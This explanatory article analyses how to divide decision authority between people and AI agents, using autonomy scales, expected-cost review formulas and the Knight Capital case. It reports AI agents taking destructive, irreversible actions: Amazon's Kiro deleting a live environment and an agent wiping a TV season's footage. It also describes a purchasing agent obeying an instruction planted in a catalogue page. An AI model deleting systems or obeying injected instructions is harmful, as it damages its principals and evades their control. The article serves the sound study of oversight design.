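# Unsafe decisions and task cost when people share decision authority with AI agents

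## Decision authority, autonomy levels and the two costs

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by using tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or place orders. Decision authority is the right to decide, directly or through a rule, whether an action goes ahead. The people who deploy an agent can keep this authority, hand it over, or divide it, for example by letting the agent read log files freely but requiring it to ask before it deletes anything. Keeping authority takes their time and attention, while handing it over means they bear the consequences of the agent's mistakes. Engineers faced the same trade-off with aircraft and undersea robots long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

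*AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a February 2026 article in The Decoder, relays a Financial Times report about an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service was down for 13 hours. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same kind of error could occur with any tool or manual change. It also says the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions.

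When an agent proposes a command that would delete an environment, what it takes to stop the deletion depends on who has the final say. If the agent may only suggest, an engineer who agrees with its plan has to carry it out by hand. This is slow, but few people type a delete command without noticing it. If the agent needs approval, it prepares everything and waits. One click then deletes the environment, so preventing a mistake depends heavily on whether the engineer reads before clicking. Under a veto, the agent announces the deletion and goes ahead after, say, ten minutes unless somebody objects. If the engineer is at lunch, the deletion goes through, whereas under the approval rule it would have waited. If the agent acts alone, the first human decision comes after the environment has been deleted.

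### Five levels, and where such scales come from

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; carries out its own suggestions only once the user approves | Plans and steers the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own tasks in parallel | Edits the plan and the agent's work; takes over at any time |
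| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works over long stretches, asking for preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses, requests changes; may have no way to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Supplies credentials; approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles itself | Reads the logs; can shut everything down |

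At Level 4, where the user is an "approver", the agent asks for approval only when it is stuck or when an action counts as consequential. An agent that asks before every action is near the bottom of the scale, because the user still drives the work. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, which puts that default near Level 1, while the agent in the Financial Times story was working at Level 4 or 5. Feng and colleagues leave open how a Level 4 agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential, and how to keep a disengaged user from approving whatever comes up. They also don't give the veto its own level, though it falls somewhere between Levels 4 and 5.

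Most other autonomy scales derive from the ten levels in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest level, the human does the thinking. Around the middle, the computer picks an action and either carries it out if the human approves (level five) or announces it in time for the human to stop it (level six). At the highest level, the computer acts and decides whether to tell anyone. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, though the 1978 report had never set out to provide it.

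A single scale also lumps together different kinds of work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. On many server teams, an agent collects the logs and diagnoses the fault unaided, an engineer chooses the repair, and a script executes it in seconds. Such a system is highly automated at every stage except the choice of action, where decision authority lies.

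*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents that run online services by the strongest thing they do without a new human decision. The levels, from lowest to highest, are scoring data, giving advice, investigating with read-only access, carrying out approved actions, and executing pre-approved, reversible actions alone. More generally, an agent's autonomy level can be defined as how much it may do without a new human decision. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 gave advice, six investigated, and only two had the authority to change anything. The audit covers only what researchers have evaluated and published, and it leaves out general coding agents. The AWS engineers had evidently given their agent more autonomy than most of these systems had.

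### Capability, permission, autonomy and reversibility

Amazon told the Financial Times that the December outage was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That defence assumes that permission and autonomy are different things, and they are. Both also differ from what the agent is able to do and from whether anyone can undo the result.

Capability is what an agent can do when nobody restricts it. Some researchers treat autonomy as part of capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which the agent still reaches a target success rate. This is a useful measure of how good the agent is, but a company can still limit what an excellent agent may do on its own. Feng and colleagues make this distinction and call autonomy a design decision. Yet their proposed test also seems to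 measure capability, because an evaluator adds human help round by round until the agent passes a benchmark, then assigns a level based on the least help that sufficed.

Permission is what the agent's credentials and rules allow it to access or change. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts permission and autonomy on separate scales, so an agent may have permission to take part in an action but be limited to proposing it, or to acting only after a person confirms. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil note that human organisations routinely require employees to ask before doing work they are able to do. In their scheme, capability sets the maximum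 autonomy, and risk, reversibility and accountability determine how far below it the agent works. They rated one of their own data-engineering agents highly for capability but deliberately held it at a lower level. Their "allowed autonomy" combines permission and independence in one grade, which is convenient for a review board but would not settle Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times.

An agent can have high autonomy, meaning a high degree of independence, even if it can do very little. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has only a calculator and runs in the background all day with no supervision. An agent that has a browser and a code interpreter and regularly asks its user for feedback can do far more but has less autonomy.

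Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, write that whether an action can be reversed depends on how the tool works and what a rollback takes in practice, not on who authorised the action. In their public-sector examples, a caseworker can amend a pending note written by an agent, but reversing a submitted filing takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. Zheng and colleagues contrast a code change committed to a repository, which a programmer can roll back, with commands sent to an industrial chemical process. AWS restored its service after 13 hours, but in October 2026 "hundreds of days" of production work disappeared, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. A producer's prior approval would not have made the footage any easier to recover.

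Separating these four shows that both sides of the AWS dispute have a point. A role without the right to delete would have made the agent's plan harmless, and a second approver might have stopped it. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access. This adds a human decision, so Amazon in effect treated the outage as partly an autonomy issue. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue that teams should write down, as requirements, what they delegate to an agent, with how much authority and oversight, and how control returns to people. Teams now tend to bury those choices in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings. At AWS, the choice was buried in an access role that was broader than anyone expected.

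### Why a level belongs to a task

If people allocate authority, a product has no fixed autonomy level of its own. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, describes the allocation as a design choice rather than a fixed property of the system. Users can configure Kiro to ask for approval before every step or before none, and an engineer might sensibly want both settings in one afternoon, letting it act freely on a test server but requiring approval on the live one.

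*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, turns this into a lookup table. A team rates each type of task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious the consequences of an error would be, and what quality the AI has shown on that type of task so far. If the task is well defined and easy to verify and the AI has a mature record, the same AI defaults to Tier 4, the most independent, when errors are internal and correctable, Tier 3 when they have moderate external consequences, and Tier 2 when they have legal, financial or safety consequences. An AI that has never done a type of task starts as "unproven" whatever its general abilities, and can improve its rating only through evidence gathered at lower tiers.

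Feng and colleagues assign levels to some products, such as Level 2 for OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent. But they tie each of their proposed certificates, which would cap an agent's level, to a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and working environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database may void the certificate. Even the capability-based measure in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* gives different levels for different domains of work.

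### Unsafe decisions and task cost

A decision is unsafe if the resulting action is carried out and causes harm that the principal (the person or organisation the agent works for) would not have accepted. This applies whether the agent, an engineer or an automatic rule approved the action. Deleting the AWS environment is an example. The definition excludes a five-minute restart that the team had agreed to, even if customers notice it, and a disastrous proposal that a reviewer stops. The harm may be lost data, downtime, a leaked file, a wrong payment or an injury, and its cost includes repair work, compensation and fines.

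Task cost is everything else that goes into finishing the job:

- computing, which covers the agent's own running costs and those of any automated checker;
- human time, spent on instructions, on reading proposals and on answering questions;
- delay, while the agent waits for an answer;
- rework, when someone has to redo good work that a reviewer blocked, or fix slips that did no real harm.

Total cost is task cost plus the expected loss from unsafe decisions, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. Repairs after an unsafe decision count only as part of the harm, to avoid counting them twice. Delay counts as task cost even when it causes harm. If a server is already down, waiting for an approver prolongs the outage, so more review is not always the cautious choice.

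Counting unsafe decisions can rank agents differently from adding up their losses. If one agent makes 40 unsafe decisions a month, each of which spoils a file worth $25, and another makes a single one that wipes a customer database at a cost of $200,000, the first is 40 times worse by count but the second is 200 times worse by losses ($200,000 against $1,000). Counts are attractive because a tester can see that an agent did something harmful without having to price it, but a low count is hard to interpret without knowing what the few failures were. Expected losses are also incomplete, because frequent small losses and a remote chance of ruin can have the same average, and a decision maker may accept one and refuse the other. Risk tolerance is the amount of harm, expected or worst-case, that the decision maker will accept in return for a lower task cost.

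### Notation

Seven symbols are enough to describe the trade-off between the two costs. The last column gives invented figures for an agent that maintains servers.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Error rate | Probability that an action the agent proposes is harmful; its reliability is 1 − p | 0.005 |
| S | Severity | Loss if a harmful action goes ahead | $2,000 |
| c | Review cost | Cost of checking one proposed action, delay included | $5 |
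| d | Catch rate | Share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops | 0.8 |
| f | False-block rate | Share of good actions that the reviewer stops by mistake | 0.05 |
| r | Cost of a false block | Rework and delay each time that happens | $40 |
| a | Autonomous share | Fraction of actions that go ahead without review | 0.9 |

The error rate p applies to a single action, so in a job of 200 actions the agent has 200 chances to make an error. Both p and the severity S vary with the kind of action, so reading a log and dropping a database should have separate values for each. The catch rate and the false-block rate describe the reviewer, which can be a person or a program. Neither rate is very useful without the other, because a reviewer that rejects every action has a perfect catch rate but lets no work through.

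The autonomous share depends on the task as well as the autonomy level. A Level 4 agent that stops for approval on one action in 20 has a = 0.95, but the same agent would have a = 0.5 on a job where half the actions were consequential. A low share also does not guarantee effective supervision. If a is zero and d is close to zero, a person reviews every action but stops almost none of the harmful ones.

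## When reviewing a single decision is worth its cost

An agent proposes one action, and someone must either allow it or pay a reviewer to check it first. Allowing it causes a loss of S if the action is harmful, which has probability p, and no loss otherwise, so the expected loss is pS.

Review replaces that single term with three. The check itself costs c, whatever the reviewer finds. The action may be harmful and still get past the reviewer, which happens with probability p(1 − d) and again costs S. Or the action may be perfectly good and the reviewer blocks it anyway, with probability (1 − p)f, at a cost of r in rework and delay. The expected cost with review is therefore

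c + p(1 − d)S + (1 − p)fr

and review pays when this is less than pS. The harm that gets past the reviewer, p(1 − d)S, would have happened without review too, so it cancels, leaving

pdS > c + (1 − p)fr

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents on average. The right side is the price of preventing it.

### A worked example

The running example from here on is an agent that issues refunds to a shop's customers, with invented figures. One refund in 50 is wrong (p = 0.02), and each wrong refund costs the shop $1,000. Reviewing a refund costs $2. The reviewer stops 80% of the wrong refunds but also blocks 5% of the good ones, and each false block costs $10 to sort out.

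| Expected cost per refund | S = $1,000 | S = $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without review, pS | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| Checking, c | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Harm that the reviewer misses, p(1 − d)S | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| False blocks, (1 − p)fr | $0.49 | $0.49 |
| With review, total | $6.49 | $2.89 |

Reviewing a refund saves $13.51 on average when a mistake costs $1,000, but loses 89 cents when a mistake costs $100. Review breaks even when a mistake costs (c + (1 − p)fr) / pd, which is $2.49 / 0.016, or about $156.

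Reviewing a $100 refund would not be worthwhile even if the reviewer stopped every wrong refund, because checks and false blocks would cost $2.49 to prevent an expected loss of $2.00. At $1,000, review is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only one wrong refund in eight. The server-maintenance figures in the earlier table of symbols give a closer result, with an expected cost of $10.00 without review and $8.99 with it, because a check costs $5 and a false block $40.

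In some real cases, checking a decision costs far more than it can be expected to save. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyzes an alert that tells a control-room operator a milk container is empty. The operator can start cleaning it at once or go and look first. If the operator also thinks the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997, so going to look would almost certainly waste 750 shekels. Skipping the check risks losing 5,040 shekels, but the probability of that is only 0.00003, so the expected loss is well under one shekel. The operator should follow the alert even when he or she suspects it is false, because the alert is much more reliable than the operator. The paper therefore puts the operator's share of responsibility for the outcome at zero, although the operator formally makes the decision.

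### How strict the reviewer should be

The rule treats d and f as given, but a reviewer can raise both by being stricter. The term (1 − p)fr penalizes the extra false blocks, in line with the point in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) that false alarms need a limit or a penalty.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of deciding from uncertain evidence whether something is there, can be used to calculate how strict a reviewer should be. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best strictness depends on how common the targets are and on the ratio of the payoffs for correct and incorrect actions. A reviewer should therefore block an action when the chance of harm, judged after looking at the action, exceeds r / (S + r), where r is the cost of a false block and S is the cost of allowing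 a harmful action. If a false block costs $10 and a wrong refund costs $1,000, the threshold is about 1%, so the reviewer should block a refund that is 98% likely to be fine.

The reviewer in the running example is too lenient by this standard. If the evidence for good and bad refunds follows two bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, the reviewer could stop 94% of the bad refunds while also blocking 17% of the good ones. The expected cost would fall from $6.49 to $4.92 per refund, though customers waiting for their money would complain more.

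### Software that acts, asks or does nothing

The idea of comparing expected values before software acts predates language-model agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that worked on top of Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar with its best guess filled in, asked the user, or did nothing.

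Call that probability q. Horvitz gives each combination of action and intention a utility, u, between zero and one. With A for acting, G for the user having the goal, and ¬ for "not", the expected utilities are

acting: q·u(A,G) + (1 − q)·u(A,¬G)

not acting: q·u(¬A,G) + (1 − q)·u(¬A,¬G)

Setting the two equal gives the threshold above which the software should act:

q* = x / (x + y)

Here x = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is what the user loses from an unwanted action, and y = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is what the user gains from a wanted one. As the loss from an unwanted action grows, the software needs a higher probability that the user wants the action before it acts.

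Asking adds a third line to the comparison. It is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but not as good as simply doing the right thing. These invented utilities show the effect:

| | User wants the meeting | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the software can't ask the user, it should act when q is above 53%. If it can ask, it should do nothing when q is below 25%, ask when q is between 25% and 78%, and act when q is above 78%. Horvitz concluded that software should act alone only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than the alternatives, and that the thresholds should change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help then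 does more harm.

The review rule assumes that every proposal goes either straight through or to a reviewer, so it leaves out the option of doing nothing. Suppose the shop could also block a refund automatically and handle it some other way, at the same $10 that a false block costs. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)r, or $9.80, whatever the severity S. Review is cheaper when S is $1,000, but its cost rises with S because the reviewer misses a fifth of the wrong refunds. Blocking becomes cheaper above about $1,830, so in this example review is the best choice only for severities between $156 and $1,830.

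LookOut's users know whether they want a meeting in their calendar, so Horvitz could leave out the possibility that they would answer wrongly. People who review agents' decisions often lack that knowledge. For example, an engineer may well not know whether an unfamiliar command is safe.

### Comparing human and machine errors

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) wanted a simple criterion for deciding whether a human or an automatic system should detect failures in a machine. Their criterion requires the probability of a failure, the probabilities that the human and the automation will each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

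A reconstruction from those inputs goes as follows. Let q now be the probability of a failure, L the loss from missing one instead of catching it, and K the cost of a false alarm. Let m be the probability of a miss and g the probability of a false alarm, with the subscripts H for the human and A for the automation. The human is the better choice when

q·L·(m_A − m_H) + (1 − q)·K·(g_A − g_H) > 0

The first term is the value of the human making fewer misses, and the second is the value of the human raising fewer false alarms. Either can be negative, so Sheridan and Parasuraman's test has to be applied case by case and doesn't favor people or machines in general. They add that it can compare modes of automation, and they discuss criteria other than expected value.

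The review rule is a special case of this condition. Letting every action through is the same as using an automatic detector that never raises an alarm, so m_A = 1 and g_A = 0. A reviewer has m_H = 1 − d and g_H = f. Substituting p for q, S for L and r for K turns the condition into pdS − (1 − p)fr > 0. Subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time from the left side gives the rule above.

The general form is more useful when the alternative to a human is a program that also checks. In an experiment in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), the human operator's decision procedure correctly flagged 87% of the targets and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the other cases. The automation's procedure, which the researchers deliberately made simpler, correctly flagged 81% and wrongly flagged 18%. With the costs and error rate of the running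 example, the human's advantage is worth $2.51 per decision. If the program is free and the human's attention costs $2, the human is just worth using. At $3, the program is the better choice despite being worse on both measures.

The best choice can also change within seconds. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, compared expected losses for an engine-failure alert during an aircraft's take-off run. The pilot has a second or two to recognise the alert, judge whether it is real and begin braking. Above a critical speed called V1, the standard procedure is to take off anyway. Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should decide close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.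 In the review rule, c includes the cost of delay, and near V1 a brief delay can do more harm than a mistaken decision.

### What the rule assumes

The rule needs a value for p, and people are bad at estimating the probability of rare disasters. According to *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, people estimate proportions fairly well unless the probability is close to zero or one, and they tend to treat one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as the same. Suppose a mistake would cost $1 million and the other figures stay the same. If p is one in 100,000, a $2 review prevents an expected loss of $8 and is clearly worthwhile. If p is one in 10 million, the review prevents an expected loss of eight cents. Few people could tell from experience which of those probabilities applies to their agent.

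A constant catch rate is also a doubtful assumption. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews decades of research on people who watch automatic systems for faults. In one study, people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring task manually but fewer than 40% when automation did it. Halving d from 0.8 to 0.4 would double the break-even severity in the running example to $311. In another experiment, people caught a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. If that holds for agents, better agents lower both p and d, so the value of review, pdS, falls faster than the error rate. But Gawron calls the research sparse and contradictory, and some studies of pilots found better detection under automatic control.

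*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent or time-pressured. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. An automatic guard decides which of 125 mostly difficult actions to send to this reviewer. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of them. Turan built the fatigue into the model, so the simulation shows the effects of assumed fatigue and is not evidence of how quickly real people tire.

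If reviewers do tire like this, a review costs more than its $2 fee. Once the reviewer is past capacity, each extra check lowers the reliability of every later check by two percentage points. If ten refunds are still to come, each with an expected loss of $20, one extra check adds 10 × 0.02 × $20 = $4 of expected loss, twice the fee. A team that applies the rule to each action separately will therefore review too many actions.

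Errors that spread make review worthwhile at smaller losses. If one wrong decision leads the agent to take five more equally harmful actions, and nobody catches those, then stopping the first prevents six losses. Review is then worth its cost once each loss exceeds $26, rather than $156. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how spreading errors change the choice for a whole stream of actions. When errors do not spread, the best policy in its model is to review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the review cost, and none otherwise. When errors do spread, the best policy can be to review some actions even though the harm from each one alone is less than the cost of reviewing it.

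Some models count costs over a whole task rather than for a single decision. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) covers work in which each stage builds on earlier drafts. It adds the cost of all the checks to the loss from flaws in the final product, then looks for the schedule of checks with the lowest total. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) weights the cost of passing a decision to a person by how often the agent is likely to reach that decision during a case, and adds a penalty for each error the agent makes alone. To use either model, someone must still put a number on how bad an error is.

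### Harms that seem to have no price

The rule requires a dollar figure for the harm, and many people would refuse to put one on a leaked medical record, let alone an injury. But a clinic that lets an agent handle medical records has to decide whether to review its actions, and that decision implies a figure even if nobody states it. Horvitz made a similar point about LookOut, which let users directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. He wrote that such thresholds "imply a deeper implicitly assumed expected-utility model".

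Solving the rule for S gives the implied price. Suppose the clinic's agent leaks a record in one of every 10,000 database queries, and the costs and the reviewer are the same as in the refund example. By reviewing every query, the clinic implies that preventing a leak is worth at least $31,000. If it chooses not to have a second, equally good reviewer check what the first approves, it also implies that preventing a leak is worth less than about $148,000, provided the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

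This is most useful for comparing policies. Suppose the same clinic lets the agent send emails without review, and one email in 1,000 leaks a record. Skipping that review implies that the clinic values preventing a leak at less than about $3,100, while its review of queries implies a value of $31,000 or more. Moving the reviewers from queries to emails would prevent ten times as many leaks per check, which is an improvement even if people disagree about the value of privacy.

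Nobody may believe the implied price, since the clinic may have misjudged p or the law may require the review. Even explicit prices can look odd in dollars. Turan's calculations set the cost of letting a catastrophic action through at 50 times that of a needless escalation. If a needless escalation costs $2.50, as it does in the refund example once the risk of a false block is included, a catastrophe costs $125, which is very little for a deleted production system. Turan acknowledges choosing the ratio and notes that a less extreme one would make the best policy less cautious, but in many deployments a realistic ratio would be far higher. Ratios may still be easier to discuss than dollar amounts. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* reports that people compare quantities much better when one is no more than 1,000 times the other. The shop's manager could ask whether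 a wrong refund is worse than paying for 78 checks, the break-even point in the running example.

Setting S to infinity because no finite price seems acceptable does not justify review. If the reviewer ever misses anything, the expected cost is infinite with or without review. A decision maker can instead cap the harm, which is a matter of risk tolerance, or remove the agent's permission to perform the action. A person who then does the work by hand can make the same mistake.

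## Choosing one autonomy level for a whole deployment

The shop can use the single-decision rule to decide whether to review one refund, but few companies would repeat that calculation for every action. They are more likely to choose one setting for the whole deployment, such as requiring approval for every action or checking one in five, and keep it for months. The best setting is then the one with the lowest average cost across all the agent's actions.

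Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the average loss per decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure, such as a wrong refund that the agent proposes. H is harm, S is its severity, and A is the automation level, from 0 to 1. The outer factors are the error rate p and the severity S from the earlier sections. The middle factor is the probability that a failure leads to harm at level A. If carrying out a failed output always does harm, this is the probability that the output gets carried out. A company can lower this probability with approval steps, override buttons and faster detection, without changing the model.

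For the refund agent, A can be read as the autonomous share a. Every wrong refund in the unreviewed share goes through, and the reviewer misses a fifth of the wrong refunds in the rest, so the middle factor is a + 0.2(1 − a), or 0.2 + 0.8a. When a mistake costs $1,000, the expected loss is again $4 per refund under full review and $20 under full autonomy.

### The cheapest level

Srivastava and Sah add two costs to the expected loss to get the total cost per decision:

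TC(A) = C_auto(A) + C_oversight(A) + P(F) · P(H | F, A) · E[S | H]

C_auto is the direct cost of running the system and C_oversight is the cost of people watching it. Both fall as A rises, while the expected loss rises. At the best level, the three slopes cancel out:

C′_auto(A) + C′_oversight(A) + P(F) · E[S | H] · dP(H | F, A)/dA = 0

The company should raise the autonomy level until the next small step adds as much expected loss as it saves in running and oversight costs. The best level falls if failures become more likely or more severe, or if the chance of harm rises more steeply with automation. It also falls if oversight gets cheaper, because raising the level then saves less.

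This condition identifies the cheapest level only if each further step of automation saves less or adds more harm than the one before. The refund agent doesn't meet this requirement because its costs are all linear. Its total cost, $6.49 + $13.51a, rises steadily with a and has no flat point, so the best choice is to review everything.

Srivastava and Sah's example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. Three percent involve a failure, which costs $50,000 if it goes through. At autonomy level A = 0.9, 85% of failures go through and the expected loss is $1,275 per decision. At A = 0.1, people review every approval above $10,000, only 15% of failures go through, and the expected loss is $225. The extra oversight costs $100 per decision, so the lower level saves a net $950 per decision. The numbers are invented, and two levels are too few to show whether an intermediate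 level would cost less or how the loss changes with A between them. For example, both points fit a curve on which each 1% rise in A adds the same percentage to the loss. That curve flattens as A rises, and Srivastava and Sah's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

The autonomy level A is also hard to determine. Srivastava and Sah score who makes the decision (0 for a human, 0.5 for a system that needs human approval, 1 for the system alone), how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly people notice failures. A is the highest of these three scores, on the principle that the weakest link counts. By that rule, a lender whose staff approve the system's proposals should have an A of at least 0.5, but its A in the example is 0.1. Adding an override button to a system that decides alone leaves A at 1, so A doesn't reflect any benefit from the button.

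Automation may not lower running costs either. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) counts repeated attempts among the costs of a coding agent's work. The number of attempts can rise with autonomy because an agent that nobody interrupts can keep trying. Bhati cites a benchmark of very long coding tasks on which runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, and no configuration succeeded on more than 30% of first attempts.

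### Knight Capital and the failure probability of 0.98

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the decomposition with Knight Capital, a trading firm that nearly destroyed itself in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC, the US market regulator, set out the facts in its order sanctioning the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's share orders to the market. Old code on the eighth no longer stopped when an order was complete, and it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, which lost Knight more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The server had no automatic halt, and Knight's main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen that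 did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce.

Srivastava and Sah put the loss at $440 million, the maximum exposure at $500 million and the automation level at 0.9. They then solve

$440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

and get a failure probability of 0.98 per deployment, which they call near-certain. The inference does not work. The left side should be an average over all deployments, including those in which nothing went wrong, but $440 million is what a single deployment lost. If Knight had released software 100 times and lost money once, the average loss would be $4.4 million and the same formula would give a probability of about 0.01. What the calculation really measures is how close the loss came to a guessed maximum. With the SEC's figure of $460 million, it gives a probability of 1.02.

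It also uses the automation level, 0.9, for P(H | F, A), although Srivastava and Sah write that this probability was near 1. Using 1 lowers the answer to 0.88.

One failure is weak evidence of how often failures happen. If an analyst had picked the Knight deployment at random, one failure in one trial would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any failure probability above 2.5%. But Knight is famous because it failed, so the evidence doesn't support even that lower bound. Estimating the failure rate also requires a count of the deployments that went well. Srivastava and Sah say a proper test of their model would require this count, along with records of near misses.

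The case is more useful for understanding what happens after a failure. If the losses built up evenly, Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and a halt after five minutes would have limited the damage to roughly $50 million. For a similar safeguard, a five-minute halt combined with human approval of abnormal orders, Srivastava and Sah calculate a loss of $74 million, a reduction of 83%. That percentage depends entirely on their assumption that the safeguard would lower P(H | F, A) from 0.9 to 0.15, because they keep P(F) the same.

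P(F) determines how much the safeguard is worth. It saves $368 million per deployment when P(F) is 0.98 and $3.75 million when P(F) is 0.01. Srivastava and Sah put the cost of such oversight at $1 million to $5 million a year, which is trivial compared with the first saving but has to be weighed against the second.

A halt after five minutes limits harm more than it prevents it, so the severity E[S | H] should fall as oversight improves. But the total-cost function holds severity constant. Srivastava and Sah list this as an open question and note that an agent's failures may compound over several actions before anyone detects them.

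The function also assumes that the failure probability, P(F), is the same at every automation level. If it isn't, the condition for the best level needs an extra term, the slope of P(F) multiplied by the other two factors. Leaving out this term makes the recommended level too high if failures become more likely as automation rises, for instance because the system handles more decisions and meets more unusual cases. The recommended level is too low if failures become less likely, for instance because companies test a system harder when they intend to run it unsupervised.

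Srivastava and Sah concede that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight. The SEC's findings are consistent with that. The order router had no automatic halt, no written deployment procedure and no second technician to check the installation, although other groups at Knight had written procedures. But careless management alone could explain all of these gaps, and one firm is too little evidence to show whether automation discourages testing.

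### When unreviewed errors spread

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and orders from the only supplier it has left, at 20% above the market price. It places forty such orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one.

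The book's model of the best autonomous share allows for this kind of repetition. A share 1 − a of the actions goes to a reviewer, at a cost of c each. The remaining share a goes ahead unreviewed. On its own, each unreviewed action does expected harm h = pS, but errors also spread through other unreviewed work, which multiplies the harm by 1 + βa. The cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

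The propagation factor β measures how much errors spread. When nobody reviews anything, an error does 1 + β times the harm it would do alone. The model leaves out false blocks and assumes the reviewer catches every harmful action.

Without spreading (β = 0), the cost is c + (h − c)a, which is linear in a, so the best policy is to review everything or nothing.

With β above 0, the line bends upwards. Its slope is

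−c + h + 2βha

and setting this to zero gives

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

The slope keeps rising with a, so this point is a minimum. The 2 is there because releasing one more action from review lets earlier errors spread to that action and also lets its own errors spread to the others.

Take c = 1, h = 0.3 and β = 1.5. The best share is 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78.

| Autonomous share a | Review cost | Expected harm | Total cost |
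|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full review) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 0.78 (best) | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 1 (full autonomy) | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The same ratio arises in the refund example if a wrong refund costs $30, because h is then $0.60 and a review costs $2. On 10,000 refunds, the best policy costs $14,556, including $4,444 for review. Full autonomy costs $15,000 and full review costs $20,000. The best policy saves only 3% compared with full autonomy, but it cuts expected harm by about a third, from $15,000 to $10,111. Near the optimum, a large reduction in harm changes the total cost very little, because the reviews cost nearly as much as the harm they prevent.

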